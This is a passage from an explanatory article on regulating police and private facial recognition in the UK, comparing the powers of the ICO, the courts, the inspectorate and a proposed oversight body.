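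The boundary between police and private systems remains unsettled. *Two Cameras, Two Rules*, by Page, a teaching fellow at Birmingham Law School, argues that both should meet the same standards. Cases like Rennea Nelson's show why, since a shop's match can lead to a police arrest. A separate code for companies would leave a gap if shops could ignore it and still call the police.

The new body might also face a conflict between advising the police and judging them. The Home Office's *Options assessment* suggests it could offer guidance to forces. Advice given early can prevent mistakes, but a regulator that has approved a deployment may be reluctant to condemn it later. Separate teams for advice and enforcement would reduce this risk.

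None of these powers exists yet. The government confirmed in May 2026 that a Police Reform Bill would include them, and in July the home secretary told a House of Lords committee that she was still settling the details, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*. On 17 November Webster was still waiting for the government to introduce the Bill in Parliament.

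### Who can compel, stop or punish

The table compares the bodies that can examine police use of these tools. The last row describes the government's proposal, not current law:

| Body | Can it compel records? | Can it stop a use? | Can it impose a penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICO | Yes | Yes, with an enforcement notice | Yes, a fine |
| UK courts | Yes, within a case | Yes | Damages, and punishment for defying an order |
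| Police inspectorate | Yes | No | No |
| Biometrics commissioner, on facial recognition | No | No | No |
| West Midlands and Essex ethics committees | No | No | No |
| New York's inspector general for the police | Yes | No | No |
| Proposed UK oversight body | Not yet settled | By ordering a pause or through a court | Not yet settled |

The ICO already has all three powers, but seems to prefer cooperation. The ICO's *Executive summary of the South Wales Police and Gwent Police audit report* describes the audit as consensual, although the regulator can also order one. Forces may be more open with auditors they have invited, and a fine would come out of a police budget. But cooperation failed with the national database because the regulator didn't know what to ask for. Even an enforcement notice can work slowly, and London's Gangs Matrix lasted more than five years after one.

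A new regulator with overlapping powers could make this worse if each body assumed the other was dealing with a problem. The ICO warns that the two might also reach contradictory decisions. It wants them to have a duty to consult each other and a written agreement on who does what. That agreement should name the body that receives every bias test and set a deadline for sending it.

Without waiting for a change in the law, an ethics committee can ask the chief constable to promise in writing, before a tool goes live, to give the committee the log every quarter and to pause the tool if reviewers accept more than an agreed share of wrong matches. The chief constable could still break that promise, but would have to do so publicly.
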